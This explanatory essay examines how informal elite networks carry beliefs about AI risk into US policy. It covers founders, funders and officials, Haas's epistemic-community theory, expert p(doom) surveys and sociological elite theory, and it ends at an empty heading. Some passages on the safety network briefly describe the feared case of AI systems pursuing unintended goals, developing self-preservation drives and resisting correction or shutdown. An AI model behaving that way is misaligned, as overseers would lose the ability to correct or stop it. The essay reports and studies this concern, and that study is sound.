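# Informal elite networks and how beliefs about AI risk reach policy

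## What are informal elite networks, and which ones deal with AI risk?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. He was talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

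No official procedure required that conversation, and the public knows of it only because people familiar with the matter told reporters. Conversations like it take place in informal elite networks, which are groups of people with unusual money, authority or expertise who are connected by friendship, shared employers, patronage or private conversation instead of official roles.

Sociologists disagree about who counts as elite. Later attempts at a standard definition build on the sociologist Shamus Khan's, quoted in *Taking Stock*, Ajdacic, Schoenberger and colleagues' 2026 review of 164 studies: people with "vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource". The resource need not be money. A researcher whom ministers call when a new AI model comes out has one too. *Elite, Ruling Elite, Patronalism, and Informality* defines "informal" to cover any social connection without a legal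 and openly admitted form. Such a tie may be innocent, as when two former colleagues keep in touch after one of them joins a ministry. Ties are politically interesting because of what people do through them. *Power networks*, a chapter in a handbook on political elites, lists communicating, persuading, influencing and deciding the outcome of laws and regulations.

Lobbying is the closest thing to an informal elite network, but a lobbyist speaks for a client or an employer, usually for pay, and many countries require lobbyists to register. A friend who brings up AI over dinner does not register. A formal advisory body has appointed members and a stated task, and a government can suspend it publicly. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House called off a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang,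 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Cancelling a panel does not end its members' personal relationships. Mass movements get their influence from numbers and act in the open. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes one example, the resistance to new data centres in American towns, as grassroots and bipartisan. The word "informal" describes the channel rather than the person, since one executive can employ lobbyists, sit on a panel and also phone the president.

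### Founders, funders and officials

Three kinds of people recur in the networks that deal with AI. The first are founders, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), who started or run the companies that build advanced systems. They have technical authority because few outsiders know what the newest models can do, and they can offer well-paid jobs to researchers and to officials leaving government.

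Funders pay for research, think tanks, fellowships and start-ups. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy during most of the relevant events, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen invest in AI companies, and some also put money into politics. Grants and investments can determine whether anyone is paid to work full-time on a set of ideas.

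Officials have the legal power to regulate companies, decline to regulate them, or buy their products. They can also bring founders and funders into meetings where decisions are made. In return, they get expertise that their own departments often lack. One person can hold more than one of these roles. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's "AI czar" and went on advising him afterwards. Money can also pass between parts of the same network. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

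### What a belief about AI risk contains

AI risk beliefs concern how likely AI is to cause great harm, what kind of harm, how soon, and what governments should do. People in the field often summarize these beliefs as a single number, "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but this leaves out most of what an official would need to know.

Expert estimates of likelihood alone vary widely. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which serves as a benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave very high figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99%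 from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Estimates may also answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives a figure of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time limit stated. It also gives a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which applies to the next three years and only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

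The kind of harm matters just as much, because "catastrophe" can refer to harms of very different sizes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings (the Delphi method). The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. In an earlier forecasting tournament that the paper cites, participants put human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The two results are compatible, but an official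 who hears only "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" could badly misread either.

Researchers' predictions about AI timing depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would match people at most professions by 2047. When the question was about the "full automation of labor", the median date moved by more than 69 years. Field also warns that survey results only a few years old may no longer hold.

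People with similar fears about AI also disagree about the remedy. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10–25%, and Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, quotes both statements. Amodei and Altman state fears close to those of people who want a halt, but they run companies that build the technology.

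A person can therefore accept one part of the package and reject another, and many do. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the experts held both views.

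However, people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the dangers overstated and wanted advanced AI sooner. People in the other expected AI to become uncontrollable agents with drives of their own, and they knew more of the safety literature. Reading the literature may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more of it. The sample is also limited, since only a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied. Most of the safety researchers who did came through a single fellowship programme, so some of their agreement may reflect their shared social circle.

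### The safety network

The safety network consists of people and organisations concerned about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers very large numbers of people. Its early thinkers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It now includes research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), funders such as Coefficient Giving, and many staff at AI companies. Members agree about the danger more than about how to respond. MIRI calls for a coordinated international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, as Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) show in *The Stories We Govern By*, a comparison of three manifesto-like texts. Amodei has argued for a slowdown while continuing to build AI. Others focus on technical research into keeping AI systems under human control.

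Many people in this network, though not all, have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a priority mainly for the movement's "longtermists", who consider protecting future generations from catastrophe one of the most important goals. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32.

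Effective altruism (EA) overlaps with concern about AI catastrophe but is not the same thing, though Trump administration officials have used the term almost as a synonym for that concern. Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, Scribner notes, yet neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, probably the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, came to the subject from decades of work on neural networks. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and very few of them can be effective altruists.

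### The acceleration network

The acceleration network consists of founders, investors and officials who think that slowing or regulating AI is the greater danger. Its main policy aim is to keep binding rules few and light. Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the network's best-known text, presents growth as the source of everything good and regulation as an obstacle to it. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the manifesto partly because formal organisations are less common on this side, which also means outsiders have fewer published grants and staff lists to examine. Officials in the network stress geopolitics more. Sacks argues that what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is pushing rules that would handicap the United States in global competition. In September 2026 Trump told Huang that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax".

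Many people in this network stand to gain financially from fast growth in AI, and so do the founders who warn of catastrophe. Financial interest does no more to refute one side's beliefs than the other's.

The two networks overlap. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang all signed the September accord. MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to transform civilisation, but they disagree about whether people will survive.

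### The AI ethics community

Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community prioritise present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers who label training data. One prominent example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and it considers refusing to build a harmful system a legitimate choice. The AI ethics community generally favours regulating systems already in use, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit its ideas with informing the European Union's AI Act. Many of its members see talk of extinction as a distraction that takes money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Critics in the AI safety community reply that demands for "justice" are often too vague for engineers to act on.

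The two communities mostly write papers separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so contact depends on a small number of brokers, people who link groups that would otherwise have little to do with each other. The study covers only co-authorship, not social or financial ties. Still, members of both camps supported the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research, and both camps work on making opaque models easier to understand.

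### Tie, belief and policy

Accounts of these networks often conflate three claims: that two people are connected, that a belief passed between them, and that a policy changed as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A phone call in August 2026 illustrates the difference. Trump called Zuckerberg, who objected to a proposed national AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report based on a senior White House official's account.

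If the official is right, Zuckerberg and Trump are clearly connected, and Zuckerberg conveyed a view to Trump. It is much less clear whether Trump came to believe anything new, because Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's own light-touch approach. People seek out those who already agree with them, and two friends with the same opinion may each have reached it alone. The plan had not been dropped by early September. If Trump had dropped it the morning after the call, the call would have looked decisive but might still have made no difference.

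Policy change is the hardest of the three to show because it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. An official deciding on AI faces simultaneous pressure from lobbyists, rivals, voters, foreign governments and the stock market, and several of these pressures may favour the same decision. If one conversation was decisive, there are usually no minutes of it, and those who took part have reasons to exaggerate their influence or to deny it. Academic research helps less than one might expect because, although influence is central to the idea of an elite, Ajdacic and colleagues found relatively few empirical studies of how elites exert it.

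The same test applies to every camp. Grant records can show that Coefficient Giving funded an organisation that wants stricter rules, which establishes a tie but not whether any rule changed. Andreessen's manifesto is consistent with Trump's hostility to regulation, but that alone does not show that one led to the other. Even the September accord leaves part of the question open, though several sources describe its path from dinner table to signed text. Trump's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord.

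## What is an epistemic community, and is the AI safety network one?

Part of the safety network's influence depends on officials accepting its members as experts on a danger that officials cannot assess themselves. Political scientists call a network with this kind of influence an epistemic community. Whether the label fits the safety network matters because the theory behind it predicts when governments will listen to experts.

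### Haas's definition

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose knowledge of that domain carries authority in policy debates. Members can come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

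- Values, which give members a reason to act together.
- Causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem, from which members work out what different policies would do.
- Notions of validity, the group's own criteria for weighing evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge.
- A policy enterprise, or common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably because members think this will improve human welfare.

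Haas explained the influence of such communities as a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate, often after a crisis has upset their routines. One of Haas's examples was possible damage to the ozone layer. Officials need someone to explain how the process behind the problem works and what each course of action would probably lead to, because raw data and guesses help them little. The experts who provide this interpretation also bring their own view of the world. If they then gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies or international secretariats, their view can become part of how those institutions work and outlast the crisis.

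Officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails, rather than to learn. Haas added that experts invited for such reasons sometimes move policy in a direction the officials never intended.

The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas wrote that epistemic communities provide consensual knowledge but do not necessarily generate truth, so calling a network an epistemic community does not mean endorsing its beliefs.

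The idea is older than Haas's essay. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck wrote about "thought collectives", groups with a common style of thinking, and in 1962 Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities whose work revolves around a paradigm, a shared set of beliefs and methods. According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), the sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term "epistemic community" in 1968. John Ruggie applied it to international politics in 1975, drawing on Michel Foucault's notion of an "episteme", a dominant way of looking at social reality. Haas narrowed the term to a concrete and usually small group of people whom a researcher could identify by name. In a later version of Holzner's usage, a shared faith in scientific method was enough to make a community. Haas rejected this because people with that faith can still read ambiguous data in opposite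 ways, as AI researchers often do.

Few scholars have applied Haas's definition strictly. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cited his 1992 essay, but reported that scholars rarely identify a community by its four shared beliefs. More often, they use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy.

### Other kinds of policy network

A group that fails Haas's test may still fit one of several related concepts. One is Hugh Heclo's "issue network", a loose set of specialists who gather around a policy question outside formal channels. These specialists know the subject but need not agree about it. Haas complained that research on such networks described them without examining which causal beliefs the participants shared or how much they changed policy.

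Members of an advocacy coalition, a concept from Paul Sabatier, share beliefs, but they can include lobby groups and officials as well as researchers, and they compete with rival coalitions over many years. Sabatier's framework also treats some beliefs as more basic than others, and Dunlop points out that Haas's leaves this question open. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied transnational advocacy networks, such as those that campaign for human rights. According to Cross, these networks draw their appeal from idealism, while epistemic communities rely on expert knowledge.

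The difference between an epistemic community and an interest group, for Haas, is that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, for instance, Haas distinguished the whale scientists from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied. In the same essay, Haas observed that members' informal ties give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and also discourage them from recanting later, which is a reason to doubt that many groups meet this demanding standard.

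### When officials listen

Cross collected the conditions under which earlier researchers had found epistemic communities persuasive. They are more persuasive when the issue is new, complex or politically prominent, and when officials are unhappy with existing policy. The experts need access to decision-makers and some sense of what other players will do. They do better when they shape the terms of a debate early, or work on its technical stages, than when they try to change a final decision or broad political beliefs. It also helps if rival networks are less united, if there is respected quantitative data, if the problem concerns natural systems more than social ones, and if the remedy fits what institutions already do.

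AI catastrophe meets only some of these conditions. The issue is new and complex, and heads of government now talk about it. But there is little respected quantitative data, the problem involves companies and governments as much as machines, and most economic ministries were not set up to slow down a fast-growing industry.

Cross argues that how a community works internally matters more than earlier work had assumed. A united group should be more persuasive than a divided one, and Cross traces that unity to professionalism, which has four measurable parts: selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. Among senior EU military officials, this culture is so strong that when their governments' instructions conflict with an existing consensus, they often stay away and send a deputy to read the instructions out. Cross offers the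 link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis, and has looked for it mainly among European diplomats and security officials, whose subjects are less speculative than AI catastrophe.

Even when experts agree, states limit their influence. Haas accepted that the extent to which governments follow such networks "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". An essay on postwar economic planning in the same issue suggested that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

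### Testing the safety network

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one epistemic community. They examined four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They give the example of a student who joins a reading group, finds like-minded people on a forum, chooses a career with their help and keeps reading the forum's papers after taking a job at an AI company. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also noted heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

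However, their definition is looser than Haas's. It requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not shared causal beliefs or a common policy enterprise. Membership is also a difficulty, because Haas had in mind professionals with recognised expertise. Hinton, Bengio and many technical researchers at AI companies plainly have that expertise, but a philanthropist can be powerful in the safety network without it. If there is an epistemic community here, it is a core group within the safety network. Cross mentions a study of trade negotiations that counted journalists, lawyers and officials as members alongside academics, but epistemic communities defined that broadly are hard to distinguish from Sabatier's coalitions.

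**Values.** Nearly everyone wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, but members give it higher priority. They agree less on the moral philosophy behind that priority, and many seem to be losing interest in the philosophy. *the soul of ea is in trouble*, an essay reposted on a forum for effective altruists, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now identify only as people working on AI safety. The network still meets this part of Haas's definition, which requires a shared reason to act but allows a narrow one.

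**Causal beliefs.** The network's central belief is that sufficiently capable machines may pursue goals people did not intend and resist correction. This fear long predates the network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the "dominance of the machine". Field's survey roughly measures how much safety researchers agree with one another and differ from other AI experts. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages were as follows.

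| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

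There were about ten safety researchers at most, so only large gaps between their answers and everyone else's mean much. They firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, and even more firmly the claim that people can always switch off a dangerous system. They were much closer to everyone else on the mechanism that is supposed to explain the danger, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as their own survival, whatever their main goal. The wording may partly explain the smaller gap, since the full statement said these drives emerge "spontaneously", and a believer in instrumental convergence would say that they follow from having goals at all.

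Members also differ widely on how likely the worst outcome is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of about 50% from Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. An estimate near 100% suggests that little would help except not building the technology, while 50% leaves room for technical fixes and ordinary regulation. Haas's causal beliefs are supposed to connect possible policies with their results. The network meets this requirement only in part, because its members agree on the problem but not on which policies would work.

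The case for calling the AI safety network an epistemic community is weakest on shared notions of validity. Researchers who run experiments on existing models can use the ordinary standards of machine learning, but people who forecast catastrophe have no comparable standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's judgement about timelines, technical difficulty, governance and the ways things could go wrong. Nobody has a track record of predicting such a catastrophe because none has happened, so someone who says 5% and someone who says 95% can both claim that everything observed so far fits their view.

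Outside checks seem to be rare even in technical work. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping capable AI systems' objectives and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance. These results call for caution because the sample was very small and Navaie, who was also proposing a new code of conduct for the field, did all the coding. Even so, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is below 28%.

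The network's history partly explains this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

Whether the network meets the validity criterion depends on the version of the theory. Peter Haas asked only for criteria that members accept among themselves, and the network's forums, forecasting exercises and prizes supply some. His father, Ernst Haas, an earlier theorist of the same idea, expected members to believe in reality tests that reach beyond the community. The network's technical research could meet that stricter standard with more replication, but its forecasts of extinction could not.

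**Policy enterprise.** Members want different things from governments, as the gap between MIRI and Anthropic shows. When Field asked when humanity should build AGI, most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", a preference about pace that many different laws could satisfy. But Haas wrote of common practices and did not require agreement on one bill. Members share several practices, including career programmes that steer people towards AI safety, research on making systems safer, and advocacy with governments. On that reading the network qualifies, although its members would give officials incompatible advice on what to do now.

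The technical core of the safety network is therefore a loose epistemic community in Peter Haas's sense. It fits his definition least well on the questions officials most need answered, which are how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it.

### Does it matter that AI experts disagree?

One objection is that AI experts as a whole do not accept the network's conclusions. In Field's survey, 43% of experts agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI.

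Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The survey also covered scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

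The evidence for this explanation is not strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, which included a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main source of doubt, Russell's argument should have changed opinions more than the news article did. However, one short passage is a mild treatment, and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

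The disagreement does not disqualify the safety network, because Haas required agreement within the network, not across a profession. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians may form an epistemic community within it. Cross adds that one profession can produce several communities with competing goals. AI researchers as a whole, like economists, are a profession rather than an epistemic community.

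The objection does more damage to the network's prospects of influence. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts divide into factions, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. An official who hears opposite estimates can pick the expert who supports a decision the official has already made.

### Predictions about its influence

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) was an early attempt to predict how long AI researchers would keep the attention of governments. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so this was a judgement from inside the field. The paper reviewed activism between 2013 and 2019, including the campaign against autonomous weapons and a letter in which 3,000 Google employees opposed a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew. Belfield found that Cross's conditions then favoured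 the AI community, but predicted that over the next few years the issue would lose its novelty, the terms of debate would harden, and the subject might become more political. Belfield wrote that the window of influence "may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close".

That forecast now looks about half right. AI did become more political, to the point that Trump administration officials use "effective altruism" as an insult. But the window opened much wider before it shrank. In 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Belfield had allowed for something like this, noting that technical breakthroughs might keep creating new policy problems. The window has not closed, given the White House accord of September 2026. But the idea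 for that accord came from Zuckerberg, who is not a member of the safety network, so an issue can stay open to influence even as the people who first raised it lose their influence over it.

Belfield was also judging a much broader group. The paper's "AI community" covered researchers, engineers and campaigners of every kind, and its list of organisations they had founded included the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute as well as OpenAI. Belfield named the community's continued cohesion as a key question for the future. The co-authorship data now show safety and ethics researchers working mostly apart, so a favourable verdict on the whole community in 2020 does not automatically apply to the safety network today.

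Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025) examined why the safety movement did not achieve lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish found that the movement had many of the attributes of an epistemic community and blamed great-power competition for its limited impact. In the United States, early openness to safety regulation under President Joe Biden gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed emphasis on strategic uses of AI. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. This is largely what one would expect from Haas's limit.

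Kalish's explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Both countries are part of the same rivalry, so the comparison has no case where experts made the same argument without a rivalry. A network that disagrees about remedies and cannot validate its main forecast might have struggled even without the rivalry.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) also gives a somewhat more favorable account of the Chinese record. It traces the China AI Safety and Development Association back to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Senior figures from China's AI community helped make safety a legitimate subject for policy by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement. An internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs then developed the association, but the state continued to rank safety below economic growth.

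These outcomes also complicate Cross's hypothesis. By Cross's measures, the safety network is cohesive. Career programmes and fellowships select and train its members, forums keep them in constant contact, and they share a vocabulary that most other AI experts do not know. If cohesion were enough, the network should have produced more lasting policy. Cohesion may help experts get a hearing more than it helps their policies survive a change of government. It may also worsen the problem of validity, since people who trust one another have less reason to ask for outside checks.

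### Is the acceleration network a rival epistemic community?

A government that dislikes one group of experts' advice can look for another group. Youde (2005), in *The Development of a Counter-Epistemic Community*, studied this in South Africa, where the government openly challenged the international consensus on AIDS although the country stood to gain more than most from accepting it. President Thabo Mbeki included scientists who disputed that consensus on a presidential panel. In Youde's account, a "counter-epistemic community" developed and gave the government an alternative source of scientific expertise and policy recommendations. This community's advice suited a government that remembered harmful public health interventions and wanted to build a new African identity. Youde's later book describes how individuals shaped AIDS policy in this way despite universal condemnation from the international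 scientific community.

The parallel with AI is limited. The dissidents denied that HIV causes AIDS after scientists had already established it. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is not settled, so people who doubt it are not the equivalent of AIDS denialists. Youde's useful point is that officials who distrust one body of expert advice promote experts who will give them different advice.

The acceleration network fits two of Haas's four elements well. Its members share values, above all growth, and their preference for light regulation makes them more united on policy than the safety network is.

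Their causal beliefs are harder to establish. The closest evidence is Field's cluster of experts who see AI as a controllable tool. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. But Field surveyed researchers and engineers, not investors or officials, and did not ask about regulation. Only 17% of the sample agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry agreed slightly less than academics did. An engineer can be optimistic about controlling AI and still think safety research is worthwhile, so these answers do not establish what Andreessen or Sacks believe.

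There is even less evidence that members share a notion of validity. Andreessen's manifesto contains no procedure for checking its claims. Investors do have a test, whether a company makes money, but it does not measure whether the company's products are safe. Recognised expertise is also uneven. Huang knows a great deal about chips, but many of the network's investors and officials lack the technical expertise to judge the risk. LeCun has that expertise and shares the network's doubts about catastrophe, but this agreement alone does not make him a member.

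Cross holds that an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, because experts who appear to have another motive lose their authority. By this standard, financial interests weaken the claims of both investors and safety-minded founders.

The acceleration network as a whole looks more like one of Sabatier's advocacy coalitions than an epistemic community. Within it or alongside it, AI scientists who consider the dangers overstated and advise officials accordingly may form a counter-epistemic community in Youde's sense. To show that, a researcher would have to identify those scientists and check whether they share standards of evidence as well as a conclusion. For both networks, the best evidence would come from Haas's test of withdrawal, which would require finding a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong, waiting for it to fail, and seeing whether the people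 who made it changed their advice.

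## How do personal ties spread a belief, and when do they mislead?

Haas's theory is about officials who turn to experts for their knowledge. Officials also hear about AI from former colleagues, donors and people they meet at dinners. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s about how much power such acquaintances have, and economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how beliefs spread from person to person.

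### Do elites act together?

The sociologist C. Wright Mills began the modern argument with his 1956 book *The Power Elite*. He argued that one interlocking group of corporate executives, military leaders and government officials made the most important decisions in the United States. Mills thought that similar backgrounds and shared schools unified this group. But Wedel (2017) points out in *From Power Elites to Influence Elites* that Mills expected its members to exercise power mainly through the large institutions they ran.

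In *The Class-Domination Theory of Power*, the sociologist William Domhoff describes how policy ideas travel within such a group. Foundations fund research that fits their values and can withhold money from the rest. Think tanks use some of that money to hire experts, who present their ideas to discussion groups of wealthy people, executives and officials. A typical group has 15 to 25 members. The executives learn about policy beyond their own business and meet experts they can later recommend for government posts, while the experts gain an audience and perhaps a better job. Domhoff calls this the policy-planning network. Some ideas can reach government more easily than others through this network without anyone in it giving orders.

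Pluralists think that power is more dispersed, with different coalitions of interest groups and voters winning on different issues (Biggs 2024, *Political elites*). The pluralist Robert Dahl objected in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that elite theory can take a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If a city's visible leaders do not rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those do not either, that others stand behind them. Dahl wanted evidence from actual decisions, and called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that Mills had not tested his main claim on a range of specific cases.

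Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, replies that evidence about decisions is the hardest to get, because politicians claim credit or obscure the record, and the archives often open years later. Domhoff prefers to combine several indicators, chiefly who benefits, who holds the key posts and who wins disputes, and to accept a case only if they all point to the same group. This leaves much room for disagreement, as the two scholars' work on New Haven, Connecticut, shows. Dahl concluded that the few business leaders involved in rebuilding the city were mostly figureheads. Domhoff reanalysed Dahl's interviews, added new ones and documents Dahl had not had, and concluded that landowners and developers dominated the city. Private conversations about AI leave even less evidence.

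Even if Mills was right about the 1950s, American elites may have changed since. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite*, Mizruchi argues that business leaders after the Second World War had an ethic of civic responsibility and "enlightened self-interest", and that their successors stopped providing this leadership. A passage from the book, quoted in Bookforum's *Born to Run Things*, attributes the change to a lost "ability to act collectively". The claim remains controversial. The sociologist Andrew Collins has defended the rival view that corporations still dominate, and in *Fractured?*, Mizruchi disputes each of Collins's three pieces of evidence.

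In *The power of fragmented elites*, Mizruchi and Chu (2025) observe that the corporate elite's relative economic benefits were at historic lows when big companies were fairly united, and reached historic highs after they fragmented. This weakens Domhoff's first indicator when used alone, because a group can benefit without coordinating. AI companies may all gain from light regulation without having agreed to seek it. Public quarrels among AI founders also do not show that the founders lack influence.

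Wedel thinks that the most influential people now hold several roles at once or in quick succession, using each to help the others, instead of depending on one powerful office. Wedel's main American example is a circle of generals, journalists, scholars, officials and defence contractors who promoted a counterinsurgency strategy for the war in Afghanistan. Many of them gathered around the Center for a New American Security, a think tank founded in 2007, and nearly a dozen people attached to it soon joined the Obama administration. One blogger in the circle panned a book critical of General Stanley McChrystal without mentioning that he had recently advised McChrystal. A reader could easily have mistaken the circle's shared opinion for the separate judgements of a general, a think tank and a reviewer.

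In Iceland, a group of friends who met as students in the 1970s, two of them future prime ministers, pushed through deregulation and privatisation. Wedel calls such a group a "flex net", a close informal network whose members pool their positions inside and outside government. In 2002 the group shut down a government agency that had questioned the country's economic stability, and in 2008 the currency collapsed. Wedel chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they cannot show how common such networks are. The Afghan case also has a competing explanation, since many people already thought the same strategy had worked in Iraq.

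### Weak ties, brokers and homophily

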